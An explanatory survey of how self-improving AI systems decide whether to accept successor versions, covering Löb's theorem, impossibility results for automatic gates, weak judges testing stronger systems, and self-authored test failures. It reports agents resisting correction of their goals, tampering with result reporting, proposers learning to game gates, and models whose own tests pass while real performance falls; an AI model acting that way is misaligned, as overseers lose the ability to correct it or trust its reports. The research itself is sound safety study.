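| Realistic | By its present utility function, taking the change in behaviour into account | 5 | 1 |

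The hedonistic agent makes the replacement and then has no reason to play well. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make this change or a more damaging one by accident. The realistic agent refuses because its future self would lose games.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal according to its original utility function, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by that function in every situation the agent actually reaches. Bill Hibbard had shown earlier that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but other optimal policies could still do harmful things when two options tie. The newer theorem rules those policies out.

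In a self-improvement loop, the acceptance test should use the current version's criterion, because a new version that supplies its own scoring rule can choose one that gives it a perfect score. The test should also take into account how the new version will behave.

Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological" because these agents, by definition, correctly predict what each modification will do. Making those predictions is the hard part of deciding whether to accept a new version. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports the results, since tampering changes the agent's input and not its utility function.

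Keeping the goal fixed is harmful if the goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function. An agent that is supposed to learn the right function over time may rewrite itself to stop learning. So if the designers of a Gödel machine gave mathematics too much weight in its utility function, the machine would choose successors that keep the mistake.

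### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

An incumbent usually cannot predict everything a more capable successor will do, because if it could, it would already be nearly as capable. It can still reason about the successor in general terms, as a weak chess player can be confident that a champion will win without being able to predict the moves. This kind of reasoning is called *Vingean reflection*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares describe the aim as making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even when those versions are far more intelligent.

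Suppose the incumbent acts only when it can prove from a set of axioms $T$ that the action is safe. Its successor will follow the same rule with the same axioms but find proofs much faster. The incumbent might argue that the successor will do only what $T$ proves safe and that whatever $T$ proves is true, so everything the successor does will be safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that this argument fails, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The incumbent can't prove that whatever $T$ proves is true. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic about any consistent system strong enough to do arithmetic and to describe its own proofs. For any statement $S$:

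$$\text{if } T \text{ proves "if } T \text{ proves } S \text{, then } S\text{"}, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } S$$

Let $S$ be "deleting all the users' files is safe". If $T$ could prove that its own safety proofs are always correct, it could prove that if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove $S$. The same reasoning works for every other action, so the gate would approve anything. Therefore, if $T$'s safety proofs are always correct, $T$ cannot prove that they are.

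If the successor proposed a single action and showed its proof, the incumbent could still follow the steps and reach the same conclusion. The obstacle arises when the incumbent must approve, in advance, all the actions that the successor will later prove safe.

One way around this is for the successor to use weaker axioms. According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, the original result lets an agent trust only a strictly weaker reasoning system. Successive versions can then use the descending chain of formal systems described in *A simple model of the loebstacle*, in which each system can prove the next one consistent. Each version can therefore prove less than the one before, even if it is faster. If version 1 starts with three extra axioms and each handover uses up one, version 4 has none left and cannot approve a successor in this way.

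Schmidhuber answers a similar worry about later rewrites by pointing out that the target theorem already takes them into account. A rewrite that would lead to harmful rewrites later has a lower expected utility. This answer is correct once the machine has found a proof, but because of Löb's theorem, the machine may not be able to find one when the rewrite's value depends on trusting future proofs from the same axioms.

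Giving the system more trust in itself can cause a different failure. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show that in one formal model, simple approaches either cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites or let an agent put off an important task forever, which they call the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to make a backup once, on any day it likes. If it can prove that tomorrow's version will make the backup, it can wait. Tomorrow's version can reason the same way, so no version ever makes the backup, even though each has a proof that it will be made.

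Researchers have found partial solutions. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a construction called Marcello's Waterfall overcomes the Löbian obstacle but leads to the procrastination paradox. Two others, parametric polymorphism and the Consistency Waterfall, avoid both. Fallenstein and Soares proved that certain proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. Building on this proof, Soares (2014) shows in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* that causal graphs (networks of causes and effects) with a particular structure meet this condition. These results are about idealised agents, and none gives a way to prove that a new language model is better than an old one.

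Another approach is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They also sketch proofs that agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves if they use updateless decision theory, which means choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

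Both of Demski and colleagues' basic theorems assume that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. One version of the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, so it never really has to trust a later self. The other makes decisions one at a time, and its theorem also assumes that these decisions fit together well, which Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". The theorems are also about keeping an agent as it is. Since utility depends only on behaviour and the model puts no limit on thinking, a successor that thinks faster but acts in the same way is worth no more than the original.

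### A candidate that defeats any gate

Löb's theorem restricts gates that use proofs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic gate could be both sound and complete, accepting every improvement and nothing else. They treat the gate and each version of the system as programs. The gate receives the current version and a candidate, and must always finish and either accept or reject the candidate.

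Their first theorem uses a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let the incumbent be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. The candidate is the following program:

1. Run the gate on the incumbent and on this program.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The gate's decision about this candidate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects it.

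| Gate's decision | Candidate's output | Candidate's true score | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | The gate has accepted a version that is no better |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | The gate has rejected a real improvement |

The gate cannot test the candidate by running it and checking the output, because the candidate begins by running the gate, which would run the candidate again, and so on without end. Since the gate must always finish, it has to accept or reject the candidate before the output is available. The candidate has one fixed output, the same during the test as afterwards, but the gate cannot determine it in time.

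The same argument works for many other scores, such as the success rate on a benchmark or the expected reward in an environment. The score must depend only on what the program computes, and at least one program must score higher than another. The argument therefore does not cover scores that also depend on speed.

Moser and colleagues say that this theorem is "close to a restatement of Rice's theorem". Rice proved in 1953 that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. For a fixed incumbent, "is better than the incumbent" is such a property. Moser and colleagues' proof adds an explicit example of a candidate that the gate gets wrong. They also provide a version of their three main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

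#### Searching for one improvement

Moser and colleagues' second theorem also rules out a searcher that looks through a list of proposals and returns an improvement whenever the list contains one, even if the searcher can read the code of the program that produces the list. A self-improvement loop could make progress with such a searcher without classifying every candidate correctly.

The proof uses a list of one special candidate followed by endless copies of the incumbent. The special candidate runs the searcher on this same list and outputs 0 if the searcher chooses it, and 1 otherwise. If the searcher chooses the special candidate, it has returned a version that is no better than the incumbent. Its only other choice is a copy of the incumbent, which is not an improvement either. If the searcher reports that it found nothing, it has missed an improvement, because the special candidate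 then outputs 1.

#### Random, hidden and changing gates

Tossing coins could make a gate's decisions less predictable, but it would not get around the first theorem. Suppose that a gate with coin tosses always finishes, accepts each real improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts any other candidate with probability at most 1/3. Because every sequence of tosses leads to a decision, each candidate has only finitely many sequences to consider. An ordinary program could go through them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the candidate if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

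Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for a proposer to construct the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists. If the gate's decisions depend on its past inputs, there is a different bad candidate for each of its possible states. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program of the kind they describe. Moser and colleagues do not claim that human review would therefore be reliable.

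### What limits on time make possible

The impossibility disappears if the gate measures only what a candidate does within a fixed time. Moser and colleagues' third theorem limits the number of proposals, the time to produce each one, and the time to run each candidate. The searcher runs the incumbent and then each candidate up to the time limit, and returns the first candidate with a higher score than the incumbent. If each test takes at most ten minutes and there are 200 candidates, testing them one after another takes less than 34 hours. The searcher returns a candidate only if its *time-limited* score is higher than the incumbent's. If all the proposals arrive within their time limit and at least one would improve that score, the searcher will find an improvement.

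The candidate that refers to the gate no longer causes a contradiction. To produce an output, it would have to run the entire search, which takes longer than the time allowed for a single candidate. It times out and scores 0, so rejecting it is correct under the time-limited score. Without the limit, it would find that the searcher had not chosen it and output 1, so under the original score it is an improvement that the searcher missed.

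Moser and colleagues also extend the result, under strict conditions, to systems that interact with an environment. The number of steps, the possible actions and the possible observations must be finite, the system must have a time limit at each step, and a computer must be able to calculate the environment's probabilities and rewards exactly. A simulated warehouse could meet these conditions, unlike a real one. In every case the guarantee covers only the time-limited score, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of accepted updates in which that score rises while the true score falls.

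### What a proof gate misses

A gate can also keep soundness and give up completeness by accepting a candidate only if it comes with a proof of improvement that a simple program can check. Moser and colleagues classify the Gödel machine as this kind of gate and show that such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

Their argument compares two lists. A computer can list every pair of incumbent and candidate that the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs one after another. However, no computer can list every pair in which the candidate is better, because that list would have to include incumbents that score 0 by running forever, and no procedure can identify all of those. If the gate missed only a finite number of improvements, a programmer could add them to the first list by hand and produce the second, which is impossible. The gate must therefore miss infinitely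 many improvements.

This problem matters less than it seems for the simple score from the first theorem, because it comes from incumbents that run forever without anyone being able to prove it. If the incumbent is known to stop and output 0, any better candidate can be proved better with a record of it running and outputting 1. The problem is more serious for a score that covers infinitely many inputs. If a program scores 1 only when it answers every possible input correctly, no finite series of runs can prove that it does, and any sound proof system will fail to prove it for some of the programs that do.

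### How much this says about ordinary candidates

The theorems show that every gate fails on some candidate, but not that it fails often or on the candidates it is likely to receive. A typical candidate might be the incumbent with a retrained model and a better tool for editing files. Such a candidate does not contain a copy of the gate, and its output does not depend on the gate's decision. Moser and colleagues state that their results do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted purposes. Schmidhuber had already made a similar point about Rice's theorem, which concerns infinite sets of cases, while a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

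In practice, a proposer that sees which candidates pass can learn to predict the gate without reading its code, especially if it also sees the reviewer's comments. It can then make candidates that are likely to pass, whether or not they are better. Moser and colleagues regard their self-referential candidate as a formal counterpart of this behaviour, though it resembles it only loosely. Their candidate defeats a perfect effort to measure the true score, while real proposers usually exploit a test that measures something slightly different. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

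### Why no practical system relies on full proof

No known method can produce the kind of proof that a Gödel machine needs for a modern AI system. Somebody would have to describe the users, their software and the rest of the world in axioms, and then prove that one set of billions of numerical weights will earn more reward in that world than another.

The time needed to search for proofs is another obstacle. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof technique a share of the time that shrinks rapidly as the technique gets longer. If there are 16 possible instructions, a technique 20 instructions long gets about one part in $16^{20}$, or $10^{24}$. If producing the proof then takes a million steps, the whole search takes around $10^{30}$. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need more than 30,000 years. Schmidhuber's proof that the searcher is as fast as possible ignores constant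 factors like this one. He expects the machine to reduce them by rewriting its own searcher, but it would have to find a proof before its first rewrite. He suggests giving the machine useful theorems at the start, but leaves open which ones.

Proof is much more useful for small changes with a precise specification. A programmer or a language model might rewrite a sorting routine and supply a proof that it always gives the same output as the old one. A small program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. If a timing test then shows that the new routine is faster, there is a good case for accepting it. A proof that a candidate respects certain safety limits is also valuable because it rules out some kinds of harm, but it doesn't show that the candidate is better at its job.

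Most changes that developers want to make have no such specification. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* lists changes that a coding agent of the same name has made to itself, including a better way of viewing files, a step that checks proposed repairs, and a history of earlier attempts and why they failed. Whether a record of past failures helps depends on what the language model does with it, and nobody can derive that from axioms. Despite its name, the Darwin Gödel Machine runs each new version on a set of programming problems instead of looking for a proof.

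## Whether a less capable system can test a more capable one

Without a proof that a candidate is better, a gate has to rely on tests. In a self-improvement loop, the incumbent may have to set and mark those tests, and if the loop is working, the candidate is more capable than the incumbent. A long-standing objection is that a system cannot recognise intelligence above its own, so it cannot select for it.

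### The objection

Matt Mahoney, a programmer who works on data compression, argued on a mailing list about advanced AI that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart" (Mahoney 2008, *Is there a model for RSI [recursive self-improvement]?*). He later explained that an examiner who is less intelligent than the candidate cannot know whether the candidate's answers are right (Mahoney 2009, *to-do list for strong, nice AI*).

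The argument depends on two assumptions: that a candidate shows greater intelligence by answering questions the judge cannot answer, and that marking an answer requires already knowing the right one. If both are true, the judge can only mark questions at or below its own level, and on those a brilliant candidate may score no higher than one that equals the judge.

Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, gives a similar argument that a program cannot produce a more capable successor. Suppose a program cannot solve problem X and rewrites itself into a program that can. The rewriting could count as the first part of solving X, so the original program could solve X, which is a contradiction. The argument works only if ability is measured without regard to time. If a program takes a month to rewrite itself and then solves X in a minute, it has improved on a test that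 allows one hour for X, because it could not have passed that test before.

### The bootstrap fallacy

The objection is easy to confuse with the "bootstrap fallacy". *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) attributes this term to AI researchers and cognitive scientists, who use it for the belief that a machine could keep improving itself without limit. Their main evidence against it is that, for decades, programs that learned would improve for a while and then "run out of steam". The usual examples are Lenat's Eurisko and its predecessor, AM.

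Hall adds two more arguments for the same conclusion. The first is that chimpanzees learn but will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. The second is that any system that learns quickly needs built-in assumptions about what it will find, and those assumptions limit what it can learn.

These arguments are mostly about the proposer, whereas Mahoney's objection is about the gate. A program can stop improving because it never produces a better version, even if it would recognise one at once. Hall leans towards the view that unlimited improvement is possible, and finds the example of science most convincing. Each scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but there is no obvious limit to what the scientific community can learn, and a machine with human-level intelligence could be copied to form a similar community. Although Hall does not use it this way, the example also counts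 against Mahoney's objection, because scientists regularly accept results they could not have found themselves.

### Mahoney's model of self-improving programs

Mahoney also wrote a formal model, which Yampolskiy summarises. A goal is a function $G$ that gives a number to every possible output. A program has the goal if, given more time, its output never scores lower and always eventually scores higher. Roughly speaking, program $Q$ improves on program $P$ if both have the goal and $Q$ scores higher in the same time. Each program outputs its successor when it receives the special input $-1$:

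$$P_1(-1) = P_2, \quad P_2(-1) = P_3, \quad P_3(-1) = P_4, \ \ldots$$

The first program is recursively self-improving if this sequence never ends and every program in it improves on the one before.

Mahoney proves that the complexity of $P_n$, the length of the shortest program that produces it, grows no faster than $\log n$, because "start with $P_1$ and take the successor $n-1$ times" is a complete description of $P_n$. Only the number $n$ grows in that description. Writing down a million takes about 20 bits, so after a million generations the system contains only about 20 bits more information than the first version, plus a fixed overhead. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

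The proof assumes that no information enters the system from outside. Mahoney intended this restriction, and *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which he excludes any process that uses information not available at the start. The model therefore doesn't cover a system that repairs software for real users and learns from which repairs work.

Complexity is also a poor measure of intelligence. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on the same argument, points out that the fastest way to raise a system's complexity is to make random changes to it, which would usually damage it. AlphaZero's play, by contrast, improved enormously while its complexity hardly rose. All its training data came from its own games, so a short program with the right random seed could reproduce the trained network.

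The model doesn't support the claim about testing either. In the message that Denis quotes, Mahoney requires the agents to know the goal, how to compute it and how to test their offspring against it. But an agent that can compute $G$ can, contrary to the objection, score an output that it could never have found.

### Checking an answer without being able to find it

One of Mahoney's correspondents, Luke, replied to him in 2009 with an example from cryptography: breaking a code can take enormous computing power, while confirming that someone has broken it takes very little. The simplest version is a test of factoring, in which the judge does the following:

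1. It picks two prime numbers at random and keeps them secret. Suppose they are 7,919 and 104,729.
2. It multiplies them and gives the candidate only the product, 829,348,951.
3. It receives two numbers greater than 1 from the candidate and multiplies them. If the result is 829,348,951, the answer is right, because a product of two primes can be split in only one way.

To factor a number whose smallest prime factor is 7,919, a candidate that tries the primes in order fails 999 times before it succeeds. The judge can check the answer with one multiplication. If the primes have 1,000 digits each, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no known method for ordinary computers would find them in a practical length of time. The judge could lengthen the numbers until the current version can no longer factor them within an hour, and then give the candidate the same amount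 of time.

Mahoney had considered this kind of test a year earlier and had several objections. One is that the judge can only check success. If the candidate replies that the problem would take $10^{100}$ years because no faster method exists, the judge cannot tell whether this is a deep discovery or an excuse.

He also pointed out that nobody had proved that any such problem is hard. Mathematicians suspect that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved quickly, but this is the unsolved question of whether P equals NP. People believe that factoring is hard because many have tried and failed to find a fast method. Individual problems can also be much easier than they look. If the judge multiplies the primes 10,007 and 10,009, the product is 100,160,063, which is one less than the square of 10,008, and a candidate that notices this can find the factors immediately. In the 2008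 discussion, Mahoney concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them, and that solving one shows only that you are slightly more intelligent than whoever had failed to solve it.

A gate can work despite both limits. The judge only has to find out whether the candidate is slightly better than the incumbent, and it can do so by giving both the same problems. If a problem turns out to be easy, both solve it, which wastes some time but doesn't lead to a mistaken promotion.

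The more serious weakness is that factoring is a narrow skill. Peter Shor found a fast factoring method for quantum computers, so a candidate with access to a large enough quantum computer could pass the test without being any better at repairing software or planning deliveries.

### Verifier's law

How far the reply extends depends on how many tasks resemble factoring. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives everyday examples such as sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. His "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help:

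- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions and not just pass or fail them.

These properties would also make a task convenient to use in a gate. The law is an observation, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. But he also says a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few hard-to-check tasks that could have counted against the law.

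Wei's own counterexamples show that the reply to Mahoney does not work for tasks that are at least as hard to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

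Preparation can make checking easier. Marking a mathematics problem is trivial with an answer key, and a good set of test cases saves the judge from reading the code. But someone has to prepare these, and they cover only what that person thought of. A layperson can see that a website's photographs load but not that it is leaking passwords, so Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works holds only for what users can see.

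### Four kinds of test for a weaker judge

A judge has at least four ways to test a system that is better than itself.

| Test | What the judge supplies | What it finds out | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems built backwards from a known answer | A secret answer and a problem made from it | Whether the candidate found the answer, and how quickly | Ability at problems that nobody knows how to build this way |
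| Direct contests between versions | The rules and a referee | Which version won, and how often | Abilities the game does not use, and weaknesses both versions share |
| Predictions | Questions about future events | How close the stated probabilities were to what happened | Abilities that don't lead to a forecast, and effects too distant to wait for |
| Machine-checked proofs | A precise statement and a proof-checking program | Whether the statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement is useful, or means what the judge intended |

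A judge can build a problem backwards, starting from the solution. To test a software-repair system, it could take a working program, break one line and ask the candidate to fix it. The tests the original program passed will show whether the repair works, although faults planted this way may be simpler than the ones users report. The person setting a problem need not be cleverer than the person solving it. A commenter on *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* gives the example of the "Jewish problems", which Soviet examiners used to keep Jewish applicants out of Moscow State University. Their solutions were short and easy to check but very hard to find.

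A problem built backwards from its answer is a fair test only if the problem itself determines that answer. In an informal trial in February 2026, the blog post *Measuring ASI* asked two models to write questions that people could not answer but could check. Gemini 3.1 Pro's question required finding a particular 20-word sentence from the initial letters and two numerical totals. Other sentences might fit those clues, so finding the intended one would depend partly on luck. Opus 4.6's question listed ten words that supposedly followed a hidden rule, but the first word broke the rule that the model later gave. The answer key was therefore wrong, and a correct answer would have been marked as a mistake.

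In a direct contest, the referee only has to know the rules, so it can rank players far above its own level, as with AlphaGo Zero's gate. Mahoney imagined an agent that makes a randomly changed copy of itself and plays chess against it, with the loser deleted. He pointed out that the copy might ignore the rules and attack its opponent after losing its queen, and that once both players are perfect, the game can no longer show improvement.

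A less capable judge can score a candidate's predictions against what happens. If the incumbent gave a 60 per cent chance to something that then happened and the candidate gave it 80 per cent, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, so the candidate did better on that question. The judge needs many questions to rule out luck, and it must choose events that the candidate cannot influence, because a candidate can make its own prediction come true. The judge can also test things the candidate makes by observing their effects. Luke suggested giving an AI a laboratory and asking for a drug that would make him hallucinate, which he would grade an hour after taking it. He would not need to know any chemistry, but an hour is too short to find out whether the drug also damaged his liver.

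With machine-checked proofs, the difficulty is writing the statement to be proved. Suppose the judge wants a correct sorting routine and asks for a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A routine that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement.

### Models that write their own tests

None of these tests suits an essay or a business plan, so a gate might instead use the incumbent, or another language model, to judge which of two answers is better. A judge that cannot follow the harder answers may choose by style. Suppose the candidate gives the better answer to 60 of 100 easy questions and 60 of 100 hard ones. The judge marks the easy questions correctly, but it cannot tell which of the hard answers are better, and on 70 of those questions it picks the answer that reads more like its own writing. If the judge is the incumbent, the candidate gets 60 + 30 = 90 votes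 and the incumbent gets 110, so the gate rejects the candidate even though it gave the better answer to 120 of the 200 questions.

The evaluator may also change during the self-improvement loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, treats the evaluator as one of four things that AI systems now improve.

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied what happens when a model rewrites a program and its tests together. They gave language models a weak program for playing an Atari video game and a file of tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the code and the test results, then submitted new versions of both files. The model's weights did not change, so the system meant to improve was the game-playing program. The researchers evaluated the final program on 30 hidden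 games under slightly different conditions, such as controls that sometimes repeated the previous action.

With no gate, the models' own tests were almost useless for judging how well their programs played. Seven models each worked on five games, and all 35 final programs scored at least 70 per cent on their model's own tests, but 15 played worse than a player that pressed buttons at random. GPT-5.5's programs got a perfect score on its own tests in every game, but scored zero in Seaquest and lost every point in Pong.

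Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of failure: the model never found a good strategy, or it found one and later overwrote it, while its tests changed to reflect the new program's mistaken assumptions. In one run of the game Breakout, the program's real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, yet the program passed nearly 100 per cent of the model's own tests throughout.

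#### Why better use of the same evidence may not help

Guo and colleagues also give a limit on any gate that uses only what the agent can see. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the gate rejects a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent, and $\beta$ the probability that it accepts one that is worse. Then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

where $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of seeing each possible piece of evidence when the candidate is no worse and when it is worse. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two for any observation. Suppose the only evidence is whether the candidate passes its tests, which happens 95 per cent of the time for candidates that are no worse and 85 per cent of the time for worse ones. TV is then 0.10, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.90. A gate that accepts every pass rejects 5 per cent of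 the first group and accepts 85 per cent of the second. A more intelligent judge with the same evidence could trade one error for the other but could not reduce the total.

#### An audit the agent cannot see

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). The agent keeps its own tests, but a fixed program also runs the incumbent and the candidate on hidden games, which are separate from those used for the final measurement. If the candidate does clearly worse, the program restores the old code and tests. It reports to the agent only whether the candidate passed.

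In Breakout, SEAL produced higher average scores over three runs than using no gate for all six models tested. The score of Gemini-3-Flash's program rose from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference score of 30.5. Two rules for improving the self-written tests each did worse than no gate for four of the six models. One allowed the agent only to make its tests stricter, and the other required each candidate to beat a trivial program. Telling the agent its numerical audit scores never helped, and with Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro the average fell from 35.1 to 12.7, although the runs varied widely.

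The case for an outside audit is less clear in a smaller comparison that used the same number of proposals under each condition. This comparison included a gate that used only the agent's own tests but restored the old version after rejecting a proposal.

| Model | No gate | Gate using the agent's own tests | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
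| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

About four-fifths of the average gain came with the gate that used only the agent's own tests, and the hidden audit added the remaining 1.5 points. But in the main experiment, GPT-5.5 averaged only 7.2 with the same kind of gate, slightly less than with no gate, so the gate's benefit seems unreliable. In other games, SEAL did better than no gate in nine of 12 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in one.

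SEAL can also accept a worse candidate. In one run it accepted one whose audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while its real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the worse version stayed in place. The rule also tolerates small losses and compares each candidate only with the latest incumbent, so losses can accumulate. If the tolerance were 5 per cent, ten losses of that size in a row could take a score from 100 to about 60.

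### What remains of the objection

A judge can be less intelligent than the candidate when the task has a good check, contrary to Mahoney's claim that the judge must be smarter. The program that keeps score in Breakout cannot play the game, but it caught failures that GPT-5.5's own tests had missed. It had the advantage of measuring what happened in the game in a way the agent could not change.

The objection still applies where no such measurement exists. If a candidate recommends a 20-year research programme, the incumbent cannot wait for the result, and it may not understand the reasons well enough to judge them. It could test the candidate on shorter projects, but it would have to assume that success on those carries over to longer ones. When Yampolskiy calls testing above one's own level an unsolved problem, he means testing across all potential environments, most of which have no convenient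 check.

A new version may also change the judge itself. Yampolskiy credits Hugo de Garis with observing that a self-improving system has no higher part to evaluate its top-level structures. If the new version includes an acceptance test that would accept different versions from the old one, the current version can use the old test to choose between the two tests only by assuming that the old test is right.

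## Mathematical problems as the test

A gate for a long self-improvement loop needs tasks that a machine can mark reliably, thousands of times, without understanding how the candidate works. Mathematics has many such tasks. "How many primes are there below 10,000?" has one right answer, 1,229, and a program can compare it with the candidate's answer. If a problem asks for a proof, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step. The examiner can also choose the difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes problems that range from undergraduate exercises to research.

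Automatic marking removes a source of error that affects most other tests. Chojecki (2025), in *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks*, splits the variance of a score $Q$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Q \mid \omega)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Q \mid \omega])$$

Here $\omega$ is the system's answer. The first term comes from examiners who disagree about the same answer, and the second from differences between answers. If half of all examiners would pass an essay, marking alone contributes a variance of 1/4, the most possible for a pass-or-fail test. A proof checker always gives the same verdict on the same proof, so the first term is zero.

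Repeating the test also requires little human work, because checking a formal proof takes only computer time. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a project called First Proof, in which thirty experts refereed 39 proofs submitted by AI systems, with two or three referees for each proof. Experts would have to referee a new set of proofs for every new version.

A gate that tested only mathematics would select candidate A, which is better at mathematics, over candidate B, despite A's loss of practical ability. This is a good decision only if mathematical ability reliably indicates general ability.

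### An early proposal

*Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, a forum post from 2012 or earlier by a user called jacobt, describes a program that would improve itself using a gate of this kind. The test consists of optimisation problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as finding a proof or predicting how a protein folds. One sample problem is to choose numbers from 4, 5, −3, −5, −6 and 9 that add up to zero; one right answer is 4, 5, −3 and −6.

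The gate works as follows:

1. The candidate attempts every sample problem. A short program marks each answer from 0 to 1 and subtracts a little for each step of computation. If a step costs a millionth of a point, a right answer that takes 200,000 steps scores 0.8.
2. The gate adds up these scores and subtracts a penalty for the length of the candidate's code.
3. If the result is higher than the incumbent's, the candidate replaces it. Otherwise the incumbent gets twice as long for its next attempt to improve itself.

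Apart from a rule that no score can be negative, the candidate's overall score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i - kL\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of problems, $s_i$ is the score on problem $i$, $L$ is the compressed length of the code, and $k$ is 0.1 in jacobt's example. Without the penalty, a program could get top marks by storing the best-known answer to every sample problem. Suppose that each stored answer adds 20 units to the length. It then costs 2 points and earns at most 1, so storing it doesn't pay. A general method that adds 500 units costs 50 points, which is worthwhile if it raises the total by more than 50. jacobt did not know the right value of $k$. If it is too high, the gate favours programs that are too simple to be useful, and if it is too low, it favours memorised answers. He suggested tuning it on problems kept out of the sample.

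Commenters on the post objected that the loop could get stuck because it accepts only immediate improvements, and reaching the best available design might require a change that first makes the program worse. jacobt answered that a brute-force search would eventually find any better program, but agreed that how long this would take was an open question. AlphaGo Zero reduced the same risk by continuing to train from its latest network even when it had failed the gate.

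Another objection was that doing well on one set of problems does not guarantee doing well on others. jacobt conceded that the sample would have to resemble the problems the system would face later. The length penalty discourages memorising, but it doesn't help the designer choose which problems to include.

A third commenter argued that much of software engineering is working out what a program should do, and that the proposed system could start only after someone had done this. jacobt replied that he needed only a way to recognise a good answer, not instructions for producing one. A program can check a proof in this way, but nobody has a program that can tell whether a new website meets its users' needs.

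Another worry concerned the winning program's goals. One commenter imagined starting the loop with a simulated human brain that knew about the experiment and wanted to take over the world. Such a system could have its own reasons for solving the problems well, and the gate would measure only its scores. jacobt proposed starting with a program that had no goals concerning the outside world, but his gate would not check whether later versions had acquired some.

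### How a fixed set of problems wears out

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. The system submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer marks the answer. When the collection appeared, Epoch AI reported that models at the time solved less than 2 per cent of it. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard problems, on which the best score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

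These two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If the answer key had been wrong for all 19, a perfect solver would have scored 62 per cent on the old version. Errors on this scale cannot explain a rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent, but they could lead to the wrong decision at a gate. A candidate that solved a problem correctly would be marked wrong, while an incumbent that gave the same wrong answer as the key would get the point.

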